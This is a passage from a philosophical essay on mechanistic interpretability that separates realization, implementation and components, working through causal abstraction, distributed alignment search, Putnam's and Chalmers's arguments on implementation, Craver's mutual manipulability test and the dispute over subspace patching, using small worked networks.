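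A more detailed algorithm replaces B1 with two variables, one for whether the first object is larger than the second and one for whether it is smaller. Its final step treats the pair as matching when both are 0. This algorithm is also a constructive abstraction of the network, with H1 assigned to one of the new variables and H2 to the other. Patching H1 alone now corresponds to setting one variable in the algorithm, which correctly predicts that C will change to 1 in the example above. So H1 realizes a variable, but in a less abstract algorithm than the one with B1.

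### Components, realizers and parts of the algorithm

The two calculations let us distinguish three easily confused claims: that H1 is a component, that the pair realizes B1, and that B1 is part of the algorithm.

H1's activity is a component of the network's performance of the task. If an experimenter holds H1 at 0, the network gives the wrong output for all four inputs that begin with (1, 0), and no other unit compensates. H1 also could not solve the task alone, so it meets both conditions of Craver's working account of relevance. A unit that received the inputs but whose outgoing weights were all 0 would be part of the network without being a component of this performance.

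The state of the pair realizes B1. In virtue of its pattern of activations, the pair has the more abstract property that the algorithm records as B1 = 1 or B1 = 0. B1 cannot change unless the pattern does, but the pattern can change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while B1 stays at 0. H1 alone fails this condition, because it is 0 both when the first two objects are (0, 1), where B1 is 0, and when they are (1, 1), where B1 is 1. Geiger and colleagues likewise say that H3 and H4 together represent whether the second two objects are the same.

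The algorithm as described computes C using B1, B2 and the final comparison, so B1 is one of its parts. H1 and H2 are parts of the pair but not of B1, which has no parts in this algorithm because its comparison of two objects is a single step.

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, make a similar point about digital computers. A circuit might use voltages from 0 to 5 for the digit 0 and from 5 to 10 for the digit 1. The voltages implement the digits but are not parts of them. They argue that implementation is a mapping from the states of one system to the states of another, whereas a mechanistic explanation breaks a whole into its parts.

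Both relations appear in the thirteen-variable network. Within the network, H1 is part of the pair, and the pair is part of the network. Within the algorithm, B1 is one of several steps. The abstraction map connects the two descriptions by taking states of the pair to values of B1. Mixing these relations leads to bad arguments. For example, H1 is part of the pair, the pair's state realizes B1, and B1 is part of the algorithm, but it does not follow that H1 is part of the algorithm.

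The relations are hard to keep apart because the same units can stand in both. The pair H1 and H2 is a component of the network, and its state realizes B1. If an experimenter holds both units at 0, the network goes wrong on all eight inputs where the first input pair differs, so the pair's activity is a component in the network's performance. The relations still differ, because the pair's activity contributes to what the whole network does, whereas its state fixes the value of a variable in a description of the network.

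Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir consider two ways of fitting such descriptions into one explanation. The computational and physical descriptions could form separate hierarchies linked by implementation, or there could be a single hierarchy in which each level includes both kinds of property. In a single hierarchy, B1 and the pair would appear together, one level below the whole task. Separate hierarchies make it easier to say that two different networks run the same algorithm, while a single hierarchy makes it easier to say what in this network does the comparing. The calculations above are compatible with both arrangements, and implementation is not a part-whole relation in either.

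### Units that the algorithm leaves out

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir also warn that the levels of the two hierarchies may not line up one to one, and in this network they do not. The algorithm goes from B1 and B2 to C in one step, while the network has a layer of four units in between. In the terms of *Causal Abstraction*, the alignment "forgets" these units. Dropping a variable links the variables before it directly to those after it, so the function that computes C from B1 and B2 still includes the work of this layer. That function specifies which answer goes with which values, but not how the network gets from the values to the answer.

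The network needs this layer. Suppose the output unit took its input directly from H1 to H4. Each of those four units is the only active one on some input where exactly one pair differs, and y must be positive on those inputs, so all four weights would have to be positive. But when both pairs differ, two of the units are active, so y would again be positive, which is the wrong answer. Adding a constant to the output wouldn't fix this.

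B1 and B2 cannot be assigned to the second layer instead. K3 is 0 exactly when the first pair matches, so it contains all the information that B1 does, but it lacks B1's effects. With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the base again and a source in which the first pair matches, the algorithm predicts that C will change from 0 to 1. Patching K3 sets it to 0, but K1 stays at 1 because it has already received the difference within the first pair by another route. The output rises to 1 and C stays at 0. Every other way of dividing the four units into a group for B1 and a group for B2 also fails for some intervention.

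On every ordinary input, B1 cannot differ unless K3 differs, so K3 passes the same test of dependence as the pair H1 and H2. If realization required only this dependence, K3 would also realize B1. For the interventions to matter, the realizing state must also have the effects that the algorithm gives to B1, a requirement that the pair meets and K3 does not.

Whether the network needs every unit in its second layer depends on the task. If the objects are always 0 or 1, it doesn't need K3 and K4. Without them, the output is K1 + K2, which is 1 when exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so all sixteen answers are still right. K3 and K4 become necessary when the objects can be other numbers. On the input (2, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so K1 is 1 and the output would wrongly be 1 without K3 and K4. They bring the sum to 1 − 2.97, which makes the output 0, the right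 answer. (Even the full network fails if one difference is more than 199 times as large as the other.) The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* needs the corresponding units because it represents three shapes by pairs of decimal numbers that lie at different distances from each other.

So K3 and K4 are necessary for comparing differences of unequal size but not for the task with 0s and 1s. This illustrates Craver's point that a part is a component only relative to a particular activity. An experimenter could still use K3 and K4 to disrupt the simpler task. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), setting K4 to 1 makes the output 0 and changes C from 0 to 1. Whether K4 counts as relevant to that task depends on whether relevance means that the system needs the part or that interfering with it can change the result.

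Models of the brain can also include parts with no counterpart in the algorithm. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir discuss a model of how the brain learns from rewards. Researchers match brain areas to steps of an algorithm, such as estimating the value of an action and choosing between actions. The model also includes the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, but the thalamus has no apparent function in it. Its place in the diagram reflects the brain's connections, and the algorithm gives no reason to include it or leave it out.

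For the same reason, a list of the units that match an algorithm's variables can leave out some of the network's components. If K1 is stuck at 0, for example, the network gives the wrong output on the four inputs where only the first pair differs. It makes the same number of errors when H1 is stuck at 0. Someone who knew only the algorithm could rewrite the function for C to describe the errors K1 causes, but would have no variable to represent K1 itself.

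## The view that a causal abstraction shows realization

The missing variable for K1 is a gap only if people who say that the network implements the algorithm mean to list the network's working parts. On another view, they are describing in coarser terms what the whole network does, and their claim implies nothing about which parts do what.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the main statement of this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Under their definition of implementation, the algorithm must be a constructive abstraction of a permitted re-description of the system. They call an invertible re-description a translation, and the rotation of axes in the tiny "and" network is an example. They first present the condition as only necessary, under the slogan "no computation without abstraction", and later say they are inclined to accept it as an analysis of implementation.

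Calling this realization in Craver's sense is an interpretation of Geiger, Harding and Icard's view, though some of their wording supports it. They ask, for example, whether any causal variable in a large language model is "realized by" a non-linear representation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues likewise introduce the general relation between models as one in which the mechanisms of one are "realized by" the mechanisms of another. But Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe the shared challenge of cognitive science and interpretability as carving a system into meaningful parts that interact causally, which sounds more like a search for components.

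The definition of causal abstraction is better evidence. Its maps take a state of the network to a coarser description of that same state, so a high-level variable depends on the low-level state in the way Craver requires for realization. No step in the definition goes from a whole to one of its parts.

### From Putnam's rock to Chalmers's automata

Philosophers linked implementation to realization long before anyone applied the idea to trained networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the simplest account of implementation to Hilary Putnam's papers from the 1960s. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the physical transitions mirror the computational ones. Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam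 called this relation "realization".

In 1988 Putnam argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. A finite-state automaton is a machine defined by a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose one alternates between states A and B, and consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Light and gravity keep altering the rock, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. Putnam groups the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and the rest as B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA. A similar grouping works for any automaton without inputs, so every rock implements all of them.

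Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened on one occasion, while a real implementation must also support claims about what would have happened. If the system were in any state that maps to A, it would have to move to a state that maps to B, even in slightly different surroundings. Transitions that never came up during the seven minutes must hold as well. He does not object that the groupings are unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out Putnam's mapping.

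This requirement is too weak by itself. Chalmers shows that any system with a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it is put) satisfies it for every automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but a system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. For example, a device that only outputs 0 would, with a dial and an input record added, implement an automaton that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless of the result.

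Chalmers therefore turns to combinatorial state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of substates, each with its own rule for how it depends on the previous substates and the inputs. A system that implements the automaton must divide into elements that correspond to the substates and depend on each other in the same way. Chalmers stipulates that each element is a distinct physical region, though he mentions alternatives. Very few physical systems meet these conditions for a complex automaton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has remarked that this combination of causal and spatial conditions leads towards mechanistic explanation. In Craver's terms, Chalmers rules out trivial cases of realization partly by requiring something close to components.

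Causal abstraction keeps Chalmers's counterfactual requirement and expresses it through interventions. The hand-built network would also meet his spatial condition, since H1 and H2 are separate units from H3 and H4. Geiger, Harding and Icard drop that condition because training usually spreads several quantities over the same units. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) also omits it. The paper defines implementation as physical organisation that realises a pattern of causal state transitions, and distinguishes this from the labels an observer attaches to the states.

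### Translation and the interventions it induces

Constructive abstraction builds the maps τ and ω from separate sets of low-level variables. The high-level model is still an exact transformation of the low-level one if τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)) holds for some other suitable pair of maps. Many exact transformations lose detail, such as one from a model of computer hardware operating on bits to a model of the assembly code that the hardware runs.

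A translation is an exact transformation that pairs each state of the old variables with exactly one state of the new ones, and vice versa, so no information is lost. For example, a variable with the value 47 can be translated into two variables for its digits, with the values 4 and 7. To find how the new variables behave, one converts their values back into the old variables, applies the old functions, and converts the result to the new ones.

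An experimenter who fixes one of the new variables is doing something less familiar to the old ones. If F stands for all the original functions together, fixing the new variable X to x means replacing F with

F′(v) = τ⁻¹(τ(F(v)) with X set to x).

The system computes its next values as usual, the translation converts them into the new variables, X takes the value x, and the inverse translation converts the result back into the old variables. If X is the tens digit and x is 9, then 47 becomes 97 and 52 becomes 92. The old variable can still vary, because its last digit depends on whatever it depended on before. Geiger and colleagues prove that such interventions nevertheless combine as hard interventions do. Their order does not matter if they target different variables, and the later one overrides the earlier if they target the same variable.

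The "and" network shows why this helps. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h1 alone gave a sum of 1.54 and the wrong answer. Now define

y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 and y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2.

These rotated variables equal the inputs x1 and x2, up to rounding. The base has (y1, y2) = (0, 1), and taking y1 from the source changes this to (1, 1). Rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. Their sum, 1.88, is above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The intervention changed only one rotated variable but both hidden units.

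### Learning a rotation from a trained network

In the "and" network one can read the right rotation off the weights. For trained networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that learns it, called distributed alignment search. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable of the algorithm. The method then repeats the following steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input for each variable to be swapped.
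2. Rotate the layer's activations, replace the base's values in the chosen dimensions with the source's, and rotate back.
3. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the algorithm's output under the matching intervention.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch.

This search changes only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the method cannot stretch one direction to make it more influential.

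For the same-or-different task, the researchers trained networks with 16 or 32 units in each layer on 1.92 million examples. They then constructed 640,000 training examples of interventions for each of the three candidate algorithms. In the 16-unit network, the algorithm with both B1 and B2 had these interchange intervention accuracies:

| Dimensions for each variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
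|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The score was perfect when the two variables together took up all 16 dimensions of the layer, and nearly perfect when each took up two. Only the first layer fits well. The hand-built network's second layer could not hold B1 and B2 either.

The evidence that no set of neurons would have worked is less complete. The search that scored 0.60 tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons. In a comparison of running times, it covered 32 blocks in 31 seconds, but testing all of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would have taken about 19 years. The other attempt, which scored 0.73, started from the learned rotation and replaced each rotated axis with a nearby neuron. The learned rotation also moved most of the axes. These results make it likely that the network spreads B1 and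 B2 over shared neurons, but they do not rule out that an untried grouping would work.

Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the dimensions they had matched to B1 simply stored the objects. They learned a second rotation within those dimensions to look for a part that encoded the first object's identity, but the best accuracy was 0.51, about chance. They also applied the method to networks with random weights that performed at chance. In small networks it could not raise the accuracy at all. It succeeded only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, and far larger than in the trained networks. The search alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the perfect score.

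Researchers have since extended the method. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the search also learns the number of dimensions, which previously had to be set by hand. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version that allows any learnable, invertible map and reserves one set of dimensions for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. *Arithmetic in the Wild* still looks for a variable in a small part of a rotated space, as the original method did.

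There is good reason to count variables found by rotating the activations as realized by the network. In the "and" network, the choice of axes is arbitrary because the output depends only on a weighted sum of the hidden units. The case is less clear for the same-or-different network, where each unit separately replaces negative values with zero, so the individual units have a special role. But each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the units before it, and a weighted sum can pick out a rotated direction as easily as a single neuron. A quantity that lies along such a direction is therefore directly available to the rest of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb, taking linearly decodable information to be easy for later stages to read out. This argument doesn't extend to every invertible re-description of the activations.

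### A circuit that implements the algorithm with an idle variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard provide a hard case for their own definition, a circuit they call M*. It has the same four inputs and the same output as the algorithm, but different variables in between:

- D1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise
- D2 = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise
- C = D2

D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies it. D1 computes the relation within the first pair, but nothing downstream depends on D1.

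Without translation, the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of M*. In the algorithm, C depends on both B1 and B2. In M*, the only intermediate variable that affects C is D2, and it cannot belong to two separate sets. A translation avoids this problem. It keeps D1 under the name B1 and replaces D2 with a new variable, B2, which is 1 when D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise:

| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | C |
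|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new variable is the relation within the second pair. If the first pair matches, D2 is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. If the first pair differs, D2 is 0 exactly when the second pair matches. So the second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2. The table also works in reverse, since D2 is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. C copies D2, so in the new variables C is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. The translated circuit is therefore the algorithm, and M* counts as implementing it.

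Setting B1 to 0 in the algorithm corresponds to a more complicated change in M*. In the algorithm, B1 is fixed at 0 and B2 is still 1 when A3 equals A4. In M*, D1 is therefore always 0. D2 must be 1 when B1 equals B2, so it is now 1 when A3 and A4 differ. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), this changes D1 from 1 to 0, D2 from 0 to 1, and C from 0 to 1, as in the algorithm. Setting only D1 to 0 leaves C at 0, so the intervention works only because it also rewrites the function that produces the answer.

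D1 is not a component of M*'s performance, because holding it at either value leaves all sixteen answers unchanged. Whether D1 realizes B1 is harder to assess, because D1 always has the same value as B1 but, like K3 in the hand-built network, lacks B1's effects. The joint state of D1 and D2 fixes the values of B1 and B2, and setting it to any row of the table gives the right value of C. The joint state therefore realizes the algorithm's intermediate state as a whole, although no separate state with the right effects realizes B1. M* shows that an algorithm can be an abstraction of a translated system even when one of the variables matched to it is idle.

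The translation is also invertible, so M* is a translation of the algorithm just as the algorithm is a translation of M*. A circuit wired like the algorithm would therefore implement M*, and two circuits with different wiring would implement each other. This does not contradict Craver's description of realization, but it means that neither M* nor the algorithm is more abstract than the other. A difference in level appears only when the abstraction discards detail, as it does in the thirteen-variable network.

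How D2 arrives at the answer also does not matter. D2 could look the answer up in a table with sixteen entries, and M* would still implement the algorithm as long as D1 recorded the relation within the first pair. M* would then resemble Chalmers's device that outputs 0 and keeps a record of its inputs. His requirement of distinct regions would exclude M*, because B2 depends on both D1 and D2. But it would also exclude the trained network if B1 and B2 share neurons there.

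Allowing only rotations and other linear maps would exclude M* but not the trained network. If the base has (D1, D2) = (1, 0) and the source has (0, 0), changing B1 from 1 to 0 must raise D2. If the base has (1, 1) and the source has (0, 1), the same change must lower D2. But the source differs from the base in the same way in both cases, so a swap in a linearly transformed space would shift D2 by the same amount each time.

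Linear maps can still make use of idle variables in other networks. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined variable then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb. They argue that such a match is not faithful to the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard could agree that the match is unfaithful as an explanation and still say that the model implements this odd algorithm relative to linear maps.

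### What the realizing state represents

An algorithm for the same-or-different task seems to involve more than a pattern of causes. If a three-year-old solves the task by this algorithm, some state of the child presumably means that two faces have the same expression. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for when an internal state or variable represents a property:

- Information: it carries information about the property.
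- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it can represent the property wrongly.

In the algorithm, B2 meets all three, provided that the inputs and the output already have meanings. Its value matches whether the two faces have the same expression, and the final step uses that value. If someone sets B2 to 0 when both faces are smiling, B2 is wrong, and so is the output as long as B1 is right. Geiger, Harding and Icard then suggest that a network's states, such as the joint state of H3 and H4, inherit their content from the variables they correspond to.

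This proposal fits well with realization, because a state has its content in virtue of its role, and the abstraction describes that role. It is harder to apply to M*. D1 carries information about the first pair, but the circuit does not use it, so D1 alone fails the second criterion. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond that the content in M* cannot belong simply to a set of internal states. They identify what has the content through the operations that correspond to setting B1. When the first pair matches, setting B1 to 1 leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged, and in that sense the circuit already represents the pair as the same. This notion of representation is very weak, because it describes how the circuit would respond to an elaborate intervention without identifying anything the circuit uses when it answers.

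Misrepresentation raises a difficulty even for ordinary networks. Suppose that a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents that pair. But another algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network implements that algorithm, under which the response is correct. To call the response an error, one has to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer two possible reasons for doing so: the simpler algorithm may be better for prediction, or the larger system may treat the response as an error and tend to correct it. Both reasons appeal to something beyond how well the algorithm matches the network under intervention.

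Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar concession about implementation in general. They acknowledge that many people feel M* does not really implement the algorithm, and they trace this feeling to a judgement about what makes a good explanation. They keep the permissive definition because it guarantees a kind of control. For every intervention on the algorithm, some operation on the system has the predicted result, and an experimenter can change one variable without changing the others. If the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to imagine what more a causal explanation could provide.

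But researchers usually want to know more than this, such as what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a true claim of implementation may not help. If any invertible re-description counts, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore separate whether a system implements an algorithm from how much the algorithm explains. On their view, M* can implement the same-or-different algorithm even though we learn very little from this about how M* reaches its answers.

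## The view that the aligned parts are components of a mechanism

A network could implement an algorithm in this permissive sense without containing any piece that performs any of the algorithm's steps. Anyone who wants to repair the network, or predict how damage would affect it, needs to know which pieces do what. Many interpretability researchers and several philosophers think that experiments on networks can show this. On their view, when some activations behave like B1 under interchange interventions, researchers have found a working part that compares the first two objects and passes on the result.

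### The case for working parts

The best argument for this view comes from interchange interventions. In the hand-built network, an interchange intervention on B1 changes only H1 and H2 in the first layer, and the later layers carry the change to the output through their ordinary connections. Rewriting the pair would do nothing if it did not contribute to the network's answer, and if it did something other than compare the objects, the answers would be unlikely to match the algorithm's predictions for every combination of inputs. The simplest explanation of the match is that the pair compares the objects. This explanation also supports predictions that the algorithm alone does not, such as which four inputs the network gets wrong when H1 fails.

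Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes a similar example in a larger network, the image recognizer InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them. Early neurons detect simple oriented patterns, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine the lines into curves. The researchers then set out to write the procedure they had inferred into a new network from scratch. If such a network detects curves, their account probably includes every essential step, although the original network might still work differently.

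Rabiza describes the new mechanists' usual strategy as breaking a capacity into simpler operations, finding the part that performs each one, and recombining the parts in a model. The entities in a network include neurons, filters and circuits, and their activities include convolution and activation. But Rabiza admits in a footnote that it might not be clear how such structures qualify as mechanistic entities, and assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of parts of the physical hardware. With this assumption, the account involves both relations that Craver separates. A circuit has neurons as parts, and a neuron, on this account, is an abstract description of something in a computer chip.

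Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a divide-and-conquer approach to explaining AI does not show how a trained system works as a whole, which society needs to know for purposes such as safety. To uncover a system's functional organisation, they recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover mechanisms. According to Rabiza, Kästner and Crook look for robust patterns that sustain the system's behaviour. Such a pattern might be a part, like a circuit, or a coarse description of what many parts do together. Finding such a pattern does not by itself show whether it is a component or something the components realize.

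*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws directly on Craver's work on levels. It argues that mechanisms contain further mechanisms, that no single division of a network into parts is the true one, and that which level matters most depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. A footnote adds that causal abstraction is similarly pluralist, because high-level and low-level descriptions can serve different goals. But a more abstract description of a part is not a mechanism at a higher level.

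One of their own examples, feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, shows why the difference matters. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. With a longer list, one feature often splits into several finer ones. For example, a feature for red might split into one for crimson and one for scarlet. A description that uses the finer features is less abstract because it makes more distinctions. But the finer features are components of a mechanism for detecting red only if the network combines them to produce its response to red.

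Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations that are, among other things, ontic and causal-mechanistic. Ontic explanations appeal to things that really exist in the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit and discover. They place the explanations at Marr's algorithmic and computational levels, which Craver reads as levels of realization, even though the comparison with particles suggests that features are components. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. This excludes an algorithm that matches only the network's outputs, but an intermediate value can match an activation that the network never uses as closely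 as one that it does use. Faithfulness as they define it therefore can't distinguish components from realizers without a separate test for components.

### Mutual manipulability

A part of a system is a component in the mechanism for an activity when it is constitutively relevant to that activity. Craver's test for constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, relies on experiments that neuroscientists already perform. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, illustrates these experiments with a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. One candidate component in the mechanism for this response is a touch-sensing neuron called ALML.

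- Bottom-up inhibition: remove or silence ALML, touch the head, and see whether the worm still reverses. If it does not, the response needs the neuron.
- Bottom-up stimulation: excite ALML with an artificial current and see whether the worm reverses. If it does, the neuron's activity can cause the movement.
- Top-down activation: touch the head and record from ALML as the worm reverses. If ALML fires, the touch that produces the movement also activates the neuron.

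Researchers do the same to networks when they switch a unit off, set it to a chosen value, or record it while the network runs. One of these results alone is rarely enough to show that the unit is a component. In an example from Craver's earlier work, blood flow in the brain rises during a mental task, but preventing the rise would not stop the person from performing it. Probing a network's activations has the same weakness. H1 in the hand-built network passes all three tests. Holding it at 0 makes the network answer incorrectly whenever the first pair is (1, 0). Setting it to 1 on the input (1, 1, 0, 0) makes the network answer as if the first pair differed. Any input that begins with (1, 0) turns it on.

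Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the top-down half of Craver's test is impossible. Craver stated the test in terms of the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one variable may affect a second variable only by way of the first. Their example is a mimosa, a plant that moves when touched. The movement consists of a release of potassium ions in certain cells, a drop in pressure there and a collapse of tissue. It supervenes on these events, so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes.

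Any cause of a change in the movement therefore also causes a change in some part. Most mechanists hold that a whole neither causes its parts' activities nor is caused by them. If so, the touch must affect the movement and the parts along separate paths, which makes it a common cause of both and not an ideal intervention on the movement. The same argument applies to every mechanism, so if mutual manipulability is a necessary condition for being a component, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read it, nothing has components. The philosopher Bert Leuridan avoids this result by treating constitutive relevance as two-way causation, but then a component and the activity it belongs to would each cause the other at the same time.

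Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest that if nobody can find a way to change a whole without also changing certain parts, the best explanation may be that those parts make up the whole. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini later developed this idea into an account called No De-Coupling. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm describe the account as positing constitution because it best explains why no one can decouple a mechanism from its components. Failure to find such a change bears at least as directly on realization, since a realized property cannot change without a change in what realizes it.

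### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can intervene on a whole activity with respect to one of its own parts, but they deny that scientists try to. Touching the worm's head only starts the process of reversing. They therefore describe an activity as a process that runs from an input to an output, with the components' activities in between. All three experiments are then ordinary tests of causation between stages of the process.

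Their revised test adds a matching condition. The activity that the experimenter stimulates or suppresses must be of the same kind as the activity that the normal input produces, and the two must overlap in their range of values. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while an experimenter drives it with a steady 80 impulses per second and sees the worm turn. The neuron is "active" in both cases, but the experimental result does not show that its normal activity contributes to the normal response. When all the conditions hold, Craver and colleagues conclude that the candidate lies causally between the input and the output, which is what they take constitutive relevance to be.

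Passing the test is sufficient for being a component but not necessary. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal spindle does not change when someone pedals, so it fails the top-down test, even though the bicycle would not move without it. Either of a person's kidneys can do the work of both, so removing one may have no visible effect. A network's weights are like the bracket because they shape every output but do not vary with the input.

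Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revision turns components into ordinary intermediate causes. They add that the revised test can never show that something is not a component, because failing it proves nothing. They also describe a candidate that passes although no influence runs through it from input to output. The candidate responds to the input only when a background condition takes the third of its three possible values, and the output responds to the candidate only under the first two. Someone who happens to run each experiment under a favourable value gets every result the test requires. Baumgartner and Casini would instead hold the background condition fixed, block the other routes from input to output, and see whether changing the input still makes a difference.

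Baumgartner and Casini's first complaint does not change the distinction between components and realizers. If a component is a step in a causal process, it still differs from a realizer because, as they themselves say, whatever realizes a causal process is not a cause or an effect within it. Their counterexample is a bigger problem for work on neural networks, where the rest of the input acts as a background condition and changes from one run to the next.

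### What an interchange intervention tests

Mutual manipulability is a test of whether a part matters to an activity, whereas an interchange intervention checks that a state carries the value the algorithm assigns. Passing one test does not imply passing the other.

A component can fail the interchange test. H1 counts as a component because it passes the matched experiments, but its interchange intervention accuracy for B1 is only 0.69. K1 is also a component, but the algorithm has no variable for it. A test for components requires only that the output change, whereas the interchange test requires it to change as the algorithm specifies.

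A state can also pass the interchange test without being a component. Suppose the algorithm has an extra variable that records the first object but that nothing in the algorithm depends on, and the network has an extra unit that stores the first object but has no outgoing connections. Swapping the unit's value never changes the output, as the algorithm predicts, so the accuracy is 1.00 even though the unit does nothing. The idle variable D1 in the circuit M* is a less obvious case, because the matching intervention also changes how the circuit produces its answer.

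Interchange interventions can still provide good evidence about components when the algorithm predicts that a swap will change the output. Running the source input shows how the state responds to an input. Writing the state's value from that run into the base run replaces the value it would have had, which combines inhibition with stimulation. The matching condition also holds for the swapped state, because some input produced the inserted value. A successful swap of this kind therefore meets most of what Craver and colleagues ask for.

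The swap does not fully meet this requirement, because the experimenter records the value in one background and writes it in another. Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample arises in this way. Testing many combinations of inputs helps, because if a unit carried the relation within the first pair only on some inputs, swaps from other inputs would write wrong values and lower the accuracy. But no number of combinations can settle whether what the experimenter swaps is a part at all. H1 and H2 are clearly parts of their network, but in the trained same-or-different network, B1 corresponds to coordinates along rotated axes.

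### Whether a direction can be a part

Mathematicians call such coordinates the components of a vector, but Craver uses "component" in a different sense. The argument for counting a direction as a component in his sense begins with the synapse, which counts as one component although it has no clear boundary of its own.

Craver also distinguishes natural divisions from arbitrary ones. Dividing his dog, Spike, into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections would be arbitrary. Biologists look for natural divisions at causal interfaces, where a fairly self-contained subsystem exchanges influence with the rest. A direction can sometimes meet this standard better than a single unit. If the later layers use a layer's activations only through their weighted sum along one direction, only that sum passes across the interface. Williams and colleagues accordingly count a direction that lines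 up with no single neuron as a possible internal component.

The main objection to counting directions as components is that a direction is a property of the whole layer. The value along it may depend on every unit, just as the height difference between two pupils depends on both pupils but is not a third pupil. A layer also has infinitely many directions, and changing one unit changes the value along almost all of them, whereas one can usually damage a synapse without damaging its neighbours. If every direction were a part, we would learn very little from dividing a layer into parts.

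This objection shows that a direction is not an object inside the layer, but Craver's definition ranks activities and properties as well as objects. A layer's variation along a direction could still be a stage between the input and the output if that variation has its own causes and effects. In the tiny "and" network it has both, because each rotated coordinate depends on a single input and contributes separately to the sum that determines the answer.

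In the trained same-or-different network, later layers can easily read a rotated direction, but the first layer computes its activations unit by unit, so the value along that direction is a by-product of many separate steps. The case for treating directions as components is stronger in a language model's residual stream, where each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Addition works the same way in every direction, so the individual coordinates have little special role there.

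### The dispute over subspace patching

A direction can also match an algorithm for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, study subspace patching, in which researchers swap activations only along one or a few directions. They warn that the swap may work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

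h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 2·h2 + h3.

Only h3 contributes to the output. The unit h1 carries the input but is not connected to the output, and h2 is connected to the output but is 0 on every input.

We can also patch along the direction that gives equal weight to h1 and h2. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) on the base and (5, 0, 5) on the source. The sum h1 + h2 is then 1 on the base and 5 on the source. Patching raises the base's sum to 5 by adding 2 to each of h1 and h2, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried the input to the output. The same happens for every other pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is perfect.

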